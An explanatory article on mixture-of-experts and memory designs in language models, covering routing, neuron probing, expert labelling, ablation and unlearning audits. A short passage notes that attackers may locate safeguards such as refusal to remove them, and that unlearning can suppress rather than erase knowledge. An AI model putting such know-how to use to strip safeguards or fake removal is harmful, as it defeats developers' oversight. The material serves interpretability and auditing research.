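# Mixture-of-experts and external memory in language models: locating, editing and auditing knowledge and behaviour

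## Experts, routers and memory modules

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its knowledge and behavioural tendencies are stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Some models also read from a memory, either a large table of learned vectors inside the model or a database of readable facts outside it.

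Engineers developed these designs largely to get more out of a given amount of computation, but the designs also split a model into parts with boundaries and addresses. The split could help people who oversee the model find where a piece of knowledge or a safeguard sits, change or delete it, and check that the change worked. Whether it does depends largely on what ends up inside the parts, which in turn depends on how a layer works.

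### The transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take on information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the two steps in this form, where h is the residual stream and FF the feed-forward layer:

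h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + FF(h′)

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it. Most methods for locating anything in a transformer start from that fact.

The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating them as a store. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

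FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key, and the function f sets negative matches to zero. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by the strength of its key's match. Each key-value pair corresponds to one neuron, and the strength of the match is the neuron's activation.

Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and a key in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers turned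 each value into a ranking of possible next words, the top word in layers 1 to 10 almost never matched the word that followed the passage with the strongest match to the corresponding key. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single pair. The layer's prediction was usually a blend of hundreds of pairs, so deleting any one pair often would not remove it.

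### Why a dense model is hard to read

The students in that experiment found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and many neurons respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single concept. Switching off the polysemantic neuron to remove the model's knowledge of a city also damages its handling of dates.

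The leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how it can arise in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a model to represent five features (properties of the input) in a two-dimensional space. When all five features were usually present, the model represented only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlapped, so an active feature also produced a weak signal for its neighbours, but the features rarely occurred together, so this interference caused little error.

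Large models have far more room for superposition. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. In a second experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron handled one feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons handled several, and eventually all of them did. Rare features are therefore likely candidates for superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people who are not very prominent, whose names must appear far less than once in a million tokens. Demands for deletion are likely to concern such obscure facts about individuals.

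Superposition remains a hypothesis about full-sized language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, so finding such neurons does not prove that superposition caused them. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations as a much larger set of rarely active features, many of which are easier to interpret than neurons. This takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the gain in interpretability may be small for that much computation.

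### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer takes the place of a single large feed-forward layer. It contains N smaller feed-forward networks, each with its own keys and values, and a router, a small trained network that decides which of them run. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ its gate weight. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's current vector x. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores ("top-k" routing) and converts their scores into gate weights, commonly with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Every other expert has a weight of zero and does not run.

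Take a layer with four experts, A to D, and a token for which the router's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. With k = 2, the layer keeps A and B. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, A's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and B's is about 0.27. The layer runs A and B, adds 0.73 times A's output to 0.27 times B's, and writes the sum into the residual stream. C and D contribute nothing. (Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before discarding the losers, which here would give A and B weights of about 0.64 and 0.24.)

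Suppose a researcher removes A from the router's list to find out what it does. The top two are now B and C, with scores 1 and 0, and their weights are again 0.73 and 0.27. B's weight has nearly tripled, and C, which was not used in the original computation, now contributes. If the researcher instead leaves the routing alone and sets A's output to zero, the layer adds only 0.27 times B's output. Both procedures count as ablation, the switching off of a component to see what the model loses, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same expert.

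The router makes its choice afresh for every token at every layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 61 layers with 384 routed experts in each, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That makes more than 23,000 experts, of which a token passes through 366. An "expert" in this sense is one small network in one layer, and nothing in the design assigns it a subject. (The same report also uses the word for whole models that DeepSeek trained separately on fields such as mathematics and then distilled into one. Those are unrelated to the experts inside a layer.)

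Many designs add a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router's scores. It can learn what is useful for all texts, so that each routed expert does not have to. Some knowledge may therefore be stored in the shared expert, where routing does not help locate it. The same is true of attention, which most MoE models do not split into experts.

Routers also need load balancing during training. Without it, an expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives even more, while other experts go untrained and the chips that hold them sit idle. One method adds a penalty to the training objective when tokens are spread unevenly across experts. DeepSeek's models mainly use a different method, in which each expert has a bias that counts towards the top-k choice. Training lowers the bias when the expert receives too many tokens and raises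 it when the expert receives too few. In DeepSeek-V4 the bias changes in steps of 0.001, and a light extra penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, discourages extreme imbalance within a single text. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi (2026) describes a method that derives the allocation from the quantiles of the router's scores.

Load balancing works against specialisation. If a few experts held all of a model's organic chemistry, a chemistry textbook would send nearly every token to them. A penalty on imbalance within each text would then favour spreading the chemistry over more experts, or giving the chemistry experts other work too. Balancing over a whole training batch interferes less, because a batch mixes chemistry, law and cookery, so each specialist can get its share of tokens. DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.0001 is small enough that it probably matters only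 when the imbalance is extreme. A more drastic choice in the same model is to pick the experts in the first three MoE layers with a fixed formula that uses only the token's identity, so the word "bank" reaches the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

In theory, experts could be easier to read than a dense layer. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2022 that most neurons are useful only in special circumstances. Neurons for German, for example, are not useful in a French text. A dense model computes them anyway, so training favours giving each neuron several jobs. An MoE model can skip whole blocks of neurons, so for the same amount of computation it can have more neurons with fewer jobs each. Elhage and colleagues concluded that MoE models should show less superposition. They reasoned from toy models, so the conclusion still needs to be tested by measuring the experts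 in real MoE models.

The argument also applies only to the neurons. Each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.2 million neurons in its routed experts, but the layer's input and output are each a vector of only 7,168 numbers. Adding experts does not lengthen those vectors, so concepts may still share directions in them.

### Trained memories and external databases

A trained memory is a large table of learned vectors, from which the model looks up a few rows for each token. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built one called Engram and tested it in a model with 27 billion parameters. Training sets the vectors as it does every other parameter, but a fixed formula selects the rows by turning the last few tokens into row numbers. Anyone can therefore work out in advance which rows a phrase will retrieve. This is impossible with a router, because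 its choice depends on the model's internal state. However, the rows are as unreadable as any other weights, and different phrases can retrieve the same row.

An external database stores human-readable entries outside the model's weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), each entry consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769. A separate annotating model wrote the 54.6 million entries from the Wikipedia text on which the main model trained. To look up a fact, the main model generates a query in words, and the software returns the value from the closest matching entry. A person can inspect, correct or delete an entry without any training, but this does not change what the weights may also have learned. The models in this experiment were small, with at most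 382 million parameters.

### Which models use which design

MoE is now the normal design for large models, and Cheng and colleagues call it the de facto standard at the frontier. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, describes the usual design as combining many small experts with top-k routing, some form of load balancing and, optionally, a shared expert. Kimi K3 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index among models with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, all but one of which have experts.

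| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 128 | 4 |
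| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |

Developers count active parameters in slightly different ways, so that column is approximate. The list also dates quickly, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) was already covering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. Still, the share of routed experts that models run has fallen, from one in 32 in DeepSeek-V3 to fewer than one in 50 in the two largest models of 2026.

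These two models also depart from the standard residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel streams and mixes them between layers. Kimi K3 retrieves the outputs of earlier layers selectively instead of adding them all up. Methods that credit each expert with its share of a plain sum need adapting before they apply to either model.

Trained memories are much less established. DeepSeek staff helped develop Engram, but DeepSeek-V4 does not include it, and the model's technical report lists such modules as a direction for future work. Among released models, MemT-1.0-Pro may be an exception. The Chinese company 记忆张量 developed it with Nvidia and released it openly on 23 November 2026. The business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *记忆张量与英伟达联合研发的记忆原生模型发布并开源* (2026), reports that it has 554 billion parameters, 59 billion of them active, and calls it "memory-native". The announcement does not explain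 how the memory works, so it is unclear whether the model looks up rows in a learned table.

Most of this work aimed at efficiency. An MoE model must store all its experts but uses computation only for those that run, and Herbst and colleagues give this as the main reason for using the design. Engram's developers likewise judged it by benchmark scores and by how little overhead came from holding the table in ordinary computer memory. Of the systems described here, only the external database was explicitly meant to be easy to edit. If experts make a model easier to understand, that is a by-product, and developers have no particular reason to preserve it when they find a faster design.

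### Facts, capabilities and safeguards

People may want to find facts, capabilities or safeguards in a model. A fact is a single statement, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and one question can test for it. A capability is an ability to handle an open-ended range of inputs, such as finding security holes in software. It draws on many facts and on skills that can't be reduced to a list of facts. A safeguard is a trained disposition that limits what the model does, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. Removing a safeguard leaves the underlying capability in place, so attackers have reason to look for safeguards, and developers have reason to find out first how easy they are to find.

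Locating means identifying the components that produce a behaviour. An expert that runs whenever chemistry comes up is only a candidate, since it may be handling subscripts or Latin word endings. Ablation gives stronger evidence because it shows what changes when the expert is removed. Even then, the result can be partial. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which researchers have found they can turn up or down using a single direction in the residual stream. This finding does not rule out that refusal is also represented elsewhere in the model.

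Editing means changing parameters or entries so that the model behaves differently on the target and nowhere else. After a fact is corrected, the model should still give the new version when a question is rephrased, and should use it to answer questions that depend on it. The bluntest edit is excision, which permanently deletes a component such as a set of experts. Successful locating does not guarantee successful editing, a point also stressed in the survey, partly because other components may compensate for the one removed, as expert C did for A in the example above.

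Auditing means checking that an edit or removal did what its makers say. A correct answer proves that a model has some knowledge, but it is harder to show that the knowledge is absent, because even a thousand wrong answers may only mean that the questions failed to draw it out.

The problem is most acute in unlearning, which tries to remove a given piece of knowledge from a trained model. The natural standard is a model trained from scratch without the relevant texts. Retraining a large model for each deletion costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing one. Many of these methods can meet their objective by making the model stop giving the answer, even if it still has the knowledge.

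The relearning test tries to distinguish knowledge that has been erased from knowledge that is only suppressed. The tester briefly fine-tunes the treated model on a little of the removed material, does the same with a model that never learned it, and compares how fast their performance rises. If the treated model recovers much faster, traces of the knowledge were still in its weights. A stricter version fine-tunes on one part of the removed material and asks questions only about another. If the two parts are independent, any answers the model recovers cannot have come from the fine-tuning text.

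## Working out what each expert does

Experts come without descriptions, so researchers have to find out what an expert does before they can sensibly edit or delete it. They count how often the router selects it on different kinds of text, probe its neurons for particular concepts, have a language model write a label for it, and then test whether the label predicts its effect on the output. Each step takes more work than the last and can support a stronger conclusion.

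### Counting the router's choices

The easiest evidence to collect is the routing-frequency difference. A researcher runs the model on two sets of text, records which experts the router picks for each token, and compares how often each expert is picked in the two sets. If an expert handles 20% of the tokens in chemistry papers and 5% of those in novels, the difference is 15 percentage points, and the expert is a candidate for specialising in chemistry. The method needs no training and scores every expert in the model. Researchers also use it to look for experts involved in refusals and to choose which experts to copy when they move knowledge out of a model.

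Early studies found little evidence that experts specialise by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on an open model with eight experts per layer, found that the router's choices at every layer were much the same for scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. Patterns related to the form of the text were clearer. For example, indentation tokens in code always went to the same experts. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) also found no specialisation by topic in a model that routed each token separately.

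Findings from OLMoE, an open model from 2024 that runs eight of 64 smaller experts in each layer, seemed to contradict this. Herbst and colleagues list its developers among those who found experts for whole domains. The size of the experts may explain the difference. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared routing on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how widely the difference was spread across experts, using an entropy that is low when a few experts account for most of it. When only each token's top choice was counted, the entropy was 3.17 in Mixtral, 1.66 in OLMoE and 1.42 in an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. The paper suggests that Mixtral's few large experts had to diversify. The contrast is weaker when every chosen expert is counted (3.15 for Mixtral and 2.80 for OLMoE), and it disappears with one of the system prompts.

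Whether an expert counts as a specialist also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) called an expert a specialist if its routing probability for one of 14 academic subjects was at least twice that for the next-highest subject. OLMoE had no specialists by this criterion.

Diffuse routing may result from ordinary training. In the experiments of *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), training with the usual prediction objective did not match experts to tasks, with or without a load-balancing penalty. Adding a term that rewarded sending each task to its own expert did match them, and accuracy was similar.

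### Why being chosen is not enough

A top-k router has to choose k experts for every token, whether or not any of them has something to contribute. A chosen expert may output a vector close to zero. It influences the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream, so Herbst and colleagues measure the length of that addition, the gate weight times the length of the expert's output:

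contribution of expert i = gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

Suppose expert A has a gate weight of 0.7 and an output of length 0.1, while expert B has a gate weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2. Although A has the higher gate weight, its weighted output has a length of 0.07, compared with 0.6 for B. Counting routed tokens misses this difference because it records one token for each expert.

A long contribution may still have little effect on the output, because it points in a direction that later layers don't use or because another expert cancels it. Even so, the length of an expert's contribution is a much better guide than the router's choice to which passages are worth reading.

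### Probing the neurons

Sparse probing measures how many neurons a classifier needs to detect a concept. The researcher collects tokens that are examples of the concept, such as tokens inside a LaTeX fraction, and tokens that are not. Each neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activations on the two groups. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on only the k highest-scoring neurons. If one neuron is enough, the component has a neuron dedicated, or nearly dedicated, to that concept. If the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

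Herbst and colleagues did this for 58 concepts in twelve models, six dense and six MoE, with k running from 1 to 64 in powers of two. Sixteen concepts were parts of speech, 12 came from LaTeX, 20 came from program code, and 10 were surface properties of text such as capital letters or digits. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, using only the tokens the router had sent to that expert. They trained on three-quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples it finds) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For each concept and each k they reported the best score anywhere in the model.

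The MoE models scored higher in all four categories, and the gap was widest at k = 1. A single neuron in the best expert often scored almost as well as 64, whereas dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores. To check that size alone didn't explain the gap, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with a similar total number of parameters. OLMoE scored much higher, although OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, beat its dense counterparts but scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that runs about 6% of them.

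All 58 concepts concern grammar, notation or spelling rather than facts or topics, so the result is not direct evidence about whether a single neuron stores what a model knows about a person.

### How much of the gap comes from selection

Reporting the best score favours the model with more candidates, and an MoE model has far more. The table gives the numbers, calculated from the layer and expert counts that Herbst and colleagues list, assuming even routing.

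| Model | Share of experts run | Candidates per concept, at each k | Test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | all parameters | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | about 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | about 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 0.06 | 6,144 | about 78 |

Both columns on the right favour the sparser models. Scores on few tokens are noisy, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose every probe in every model were really right 80% of the time and the probes erred independently. The best of 32 probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%, while the best of 6,144, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 95%. Real probes differ in quality and their errors are related, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be. The effect would produce a gap between dense and MoE models, and a trend with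 sparsity, even if their neurons were equally clean.

Keeping only the routed tokens can also inflate a neuron's F1 score, because the router has already sorted the tokens. If the router sends an expert mostly LaTeX fractions, 90% of that expert's tokens may be positive examples. A classifier that always answers "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.95 on them, against 0.67 on the balanced tokens of a dense layer.

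Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter and present the scores as upper bounds. They match models by active parameters and use the OLMo pair to control for total size. They do not report controlling for the number of experts searched or the balance of examples after filtering, or using separate tokens to select the best expert. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, rebalance the examples, and search as many candidates in the dense model, for instance by splitting each layer into 64 groups of neurons.

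The number of neurons does not fully explain the scores. Mixtral has about 3.7 million neurons in its experts and OLMoE about 1 million, yet Mixtral scored lower than sparser models. Expert neurons are plausibly cleaner than dense ones, but how much cleaner is still unknown.

### The same question in toy models

Toy models avoid the problem because the researcher knows every feature in advance. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it, as Elhage and colleagues had done for dense networks. In one comparison, a dense network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and MoE networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension. As the number of experts increased, the networks came closer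 to one feature per dimension, the level at which there is no superposition.

This is because features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere with each other, whereas any two features can in a dense network. Each expert therefore only has to keep apart the features it receives. The dense network still reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature rarity, so superposition improved accuracy somewhat, at least in this setting. The difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

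This supports a weaker claim than the probing study makes, because Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic when its direction does not overlap with those of other features, even if that direction runs across several neurons. Many experts also did not specialise. With a standard random initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented exactly one. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to language models, since their networks have no attention, do not predict words and use only artificial data.

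### Labelling whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and it receives only some tokens, it may be possible to describe the whole expert in a sentence. Herbst and colleagues tried this on hundreds of experts. They ran about two million tokens through each model in snippets of 32 tokens and ranked the snippets by the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream. They then used a language model to write a one-sentence label from 20 of the top 40 snippets and the words that the expert's output promoted most strongly at its peaks. To score the label, they gave a second run of the same language model ten more of the top snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the layer, and used it to classify which ones fitted the label.

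Most labels got F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often passed 0.9. The best cases are very specific. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets and environments in LaTeX, and its label scored 1.0. Another completes terms from role-playing games, for example by promoting "Damage Reduction" after the abbreviation DR.

A high score does not guarantee a correct label. One OLMoE expert's label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the expert responded to letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and to the website name GuruFocus. They concluded that it detects fragments of words, regardless of what the names refer to. Someone who deleted it to remove knowledge of African geography would be relying on a wrong label.

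The labels also describe only what an expert responds to most strongly, since every snippet comes from the top 40. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested the same labelling method on ordinary text, using 15 passages in which the router chose the expert and 85 in which it did not. The average F1 score was 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the original test, because the scorer's instructions were stricter and the mix of examples was different. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 in the original test and 0.26 in the new one. Even so, the labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero. A plain list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each OLMoE expert did better than the labels, scoring 0.342.

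Lasy and colleagues got better descriptions by using a sparse autoencoder to find which features predict the router's choice. For each feature, they showed the labelling model two sets of passages containing it, one where the router chose the expert and one where the router did not. These labels scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. The method needs a trained autoencoder for each layer, and expert-level labels were supposed to avoid that extra work.

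### Testing a label

A label that fits the texts may still be wrong about what the expert does to the output. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write 20 test cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only that expert's label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should act, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". To measure how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score, the researchers multiplied what the expert added to the residual stream by the model's output weights for that word.

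In most cases the labelled expert was either the largest contributor or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is weaker evidence for the label than it may seem, because OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the others contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target word at all is in the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive in 80% of cases. This is about what unrelated prompts should produce, since even routing would leave a given expert inactive 87.5% of the time.

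The experiment therefore shows that the labels predict fairly well when the router will choose an expert. It gives weaker evidence about the expert's effects. The calculation leaves out everything the expert does through later layers, and it cannot show whether the model would have predicted "room" without the expert. Testing that requires ablating the expert, ideally with the routing held fixed so that a replacement expert does not hide the loss. Herbst and colleagues advise readers to treat the labels as tentative and to check them by ablation before relying on them.

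### One task per expert, or many

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out narrow tasks, which may happen to occur mainly in one domain, rather than specialising in broad domains or simply processing particular tokens. To support this without relying on labels, they sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They then measured how far the tokens each expert received, and the words it promoted, departed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert received an ordinary mix of tokens, scoring 0.012 with 10 clusters and 0.065 with 5,000. The words it promoted were much more distinctive, scoring 0.049 with 10 clusters and 0.349 with 5,000.

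They take the higher scores with finer clusters as a sign that experts perform narrow tasks. But part of the rise is arithmetic. Merging categories can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one, so a score of this kind tends to increase as the categories get finer. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence against broad specialists, though clusters such as "subword stems" do not correspond to subjects like biology.

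Lasy and colleagues argue instead that each expert covers a collection of unrelated things. For each expert, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted the router's choice and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. The features of a typical expert fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random features would have fallen into about 16.6, and they would expect the features of an expert with a single subject to fall into one. Some experts combine odd subjects, such as preprocessor commands in C and C++ and the names of herbs and spices. Expecting a single cluster is rather strict, because a broad subject like medicine could easily fill several. But the features are far more scattered than one would expect from a one-line label.

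They give two reasons why training might favour such mixtures. The first is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a neuron. The second is load balancing over small training batches, but this explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches held four million tokens.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different parts of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues look at the passages where an expert contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues look at everything the router sends it. An expert may perform one function strongly and many others weakly. The weak functions also matter to anyone who wants to delete an expert, because deletion removes them along with the function it is labelled with.

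### The route across layers

A token passes through a set of experts at each layer, and some researchers look for meaning in the sequence. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed the token ":" through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its top-choice experts formed visibly different routes depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a clause or separated hours from minutes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports something similar for "bank" in an experimental model. The experts used for a muddy river bank and a central bank overlapped by 14% at the first two steps and 33% at the third. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found routes that mainly handle punctuation, people's names or verbs of speaking, under both ordinary routing and its own scheme.

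Ye and colleagues explain this by the limits on what a router can detect. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, so in a layer with 32 experts it responds to at most 32 directions out of several thousand. They call the part of the vector that the router can detect control, and the remainder content. The split is exact and needs no training. Across six models, the control part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. The content part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. Each layer's experts apparently transform the content into the signal that the next router uses, so each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, and together the layers sort them more finely than any one layer could.

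In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same route through layers 8 to 16 often shared a meaning across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Ye and colleagues also clustered tokens by the control part alone and by the content part alone, and nearly all clusters of both kinds were interpretable. The content clusters mostly repeated a single token (1.1 different tokens in a sample of ten), while the control clusters grouped different tokens with a similar function (4.3 different tokens in ten).

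Some of this precision is expected. With 32 experts and nine layers there are about 35 trillion possible top-choice routes, and the study used about ten million tokens, so two tokens that share a route are likely to be similar in many ways. Routes are also of limited use for removal, because deleting the experts on a route would damage the many other routes they serve. Changing the router to block the route would leave the experts' weights, and any knowledge they hold, in the model. Ye and colleagues suggest the control part as a target for steering, but leave open whether changing it would alter behaviour cleanly.

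### Models built for legible experts

A developer can design experts to be readable instead of interpreting them after training. In Monet, Park and colleagues gave every layer 262,144 experts in the hope that each would hold a single concept. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. Each layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can pair with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts. Some of them are very specific. One responds to the names of US states. Two others respond to the letters "Bay", one when the text is about the Bay Area and the other when it is about Bayesian statistics.

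To remove a subject, Park and colleagues deleted every expert whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. This removed 2.2% of all experts on average. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by 5.5 points in chemistry, 4.7 in biology and 0.8 in law when each was the target. No other subject lost more than 2.4 points in any of the removals. The drops look small partly because the version of this size answered only about 35% of the questions correctly to begin with, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

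The results for programming languages are clearer. A version of Monet trained on code wrote programs for a set of tasks, each counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. Removing the Python experts cut the success rate by 30.6 points in Python and by an average of 1.1 points in other languages. Removing the JavaScript experts cut it by 9.1 points in JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 in other languages.

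Park and colleagues also removed the experts whose activity was most correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the model's probability of producing something toxic after a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77 and left its average score on eight general benchmarks unchanged at 0.478. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 0.56 and the benchmark average to 0.467.

Deleting an expert in Monet blocks one pairing of two halves but leaves both halves in the weights, because each half belongs to 512 experts. The excision is therefore incomplete. The scores were also taken straight after the deletion, so they don't show whether further training would restore what was lost, as a relearning test would.

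Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept eight experts per layer in their model, MoE-X, and instead tried to make fewer neurons fire at once. The experts use an activation function that sets negative values to zero, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router uses each expert's weights to estimate how many of its neurons would fire, and tends to choose experts where few would. To measure the effect, they trained models on records of chess games, where neurons can be checked against the actual state of the board. One score measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and the other measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons together.

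| Chess model | Best single neuron | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |

The ordinary MoE model beat the dense one without any filtering of tokens by expert, which gives some independent support to the probing results, although it too had more neurons to choose from. Nearly all of MoE-X's further gain came from its activation function, which raised reconstruction to 0.829 without the special router. Monet did worse than the plain dense model, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they share parts. Yang and colleagues developed a competing design and tested neurons in a small chess model, so their finding does not refute Monet's results on removing subjects, but it does cast doubt on "monosemantic"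 as a general description.

Both of these leave the outputs of the chosen experts overlapping in the residual stream, however specialised the experts are. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) address this in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, a more recent design that gives each of 768 experts a single coordinate of the layer's output to write to. They had a language model describe each coordinate, then measured how much better the description fitted new passages than a description of another coordinate did. The average score was 0.523, against 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for an ordinary MoE model. Even if MoE models do have cleaner neurons inside their experts, this evidently does not make the layer's output easier to interpret. The separation holds only within one layer's output, because attention and later layers can mix the coordinates again.

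Mankash and colleagues also tested the coordinates by intervention. They took the seven largest positive values active on the prompt "A right angle is 90" and added them at the same places while the model processed "A rectangle has four". The model's prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees".

How much quality drops depends on the comparison. The first two columns of results below are for models of roughly equal size or computation, except that MoE-X uses 555 million parameters per token while the dense model uses 354 million. Perplexity and loss both measure errors in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

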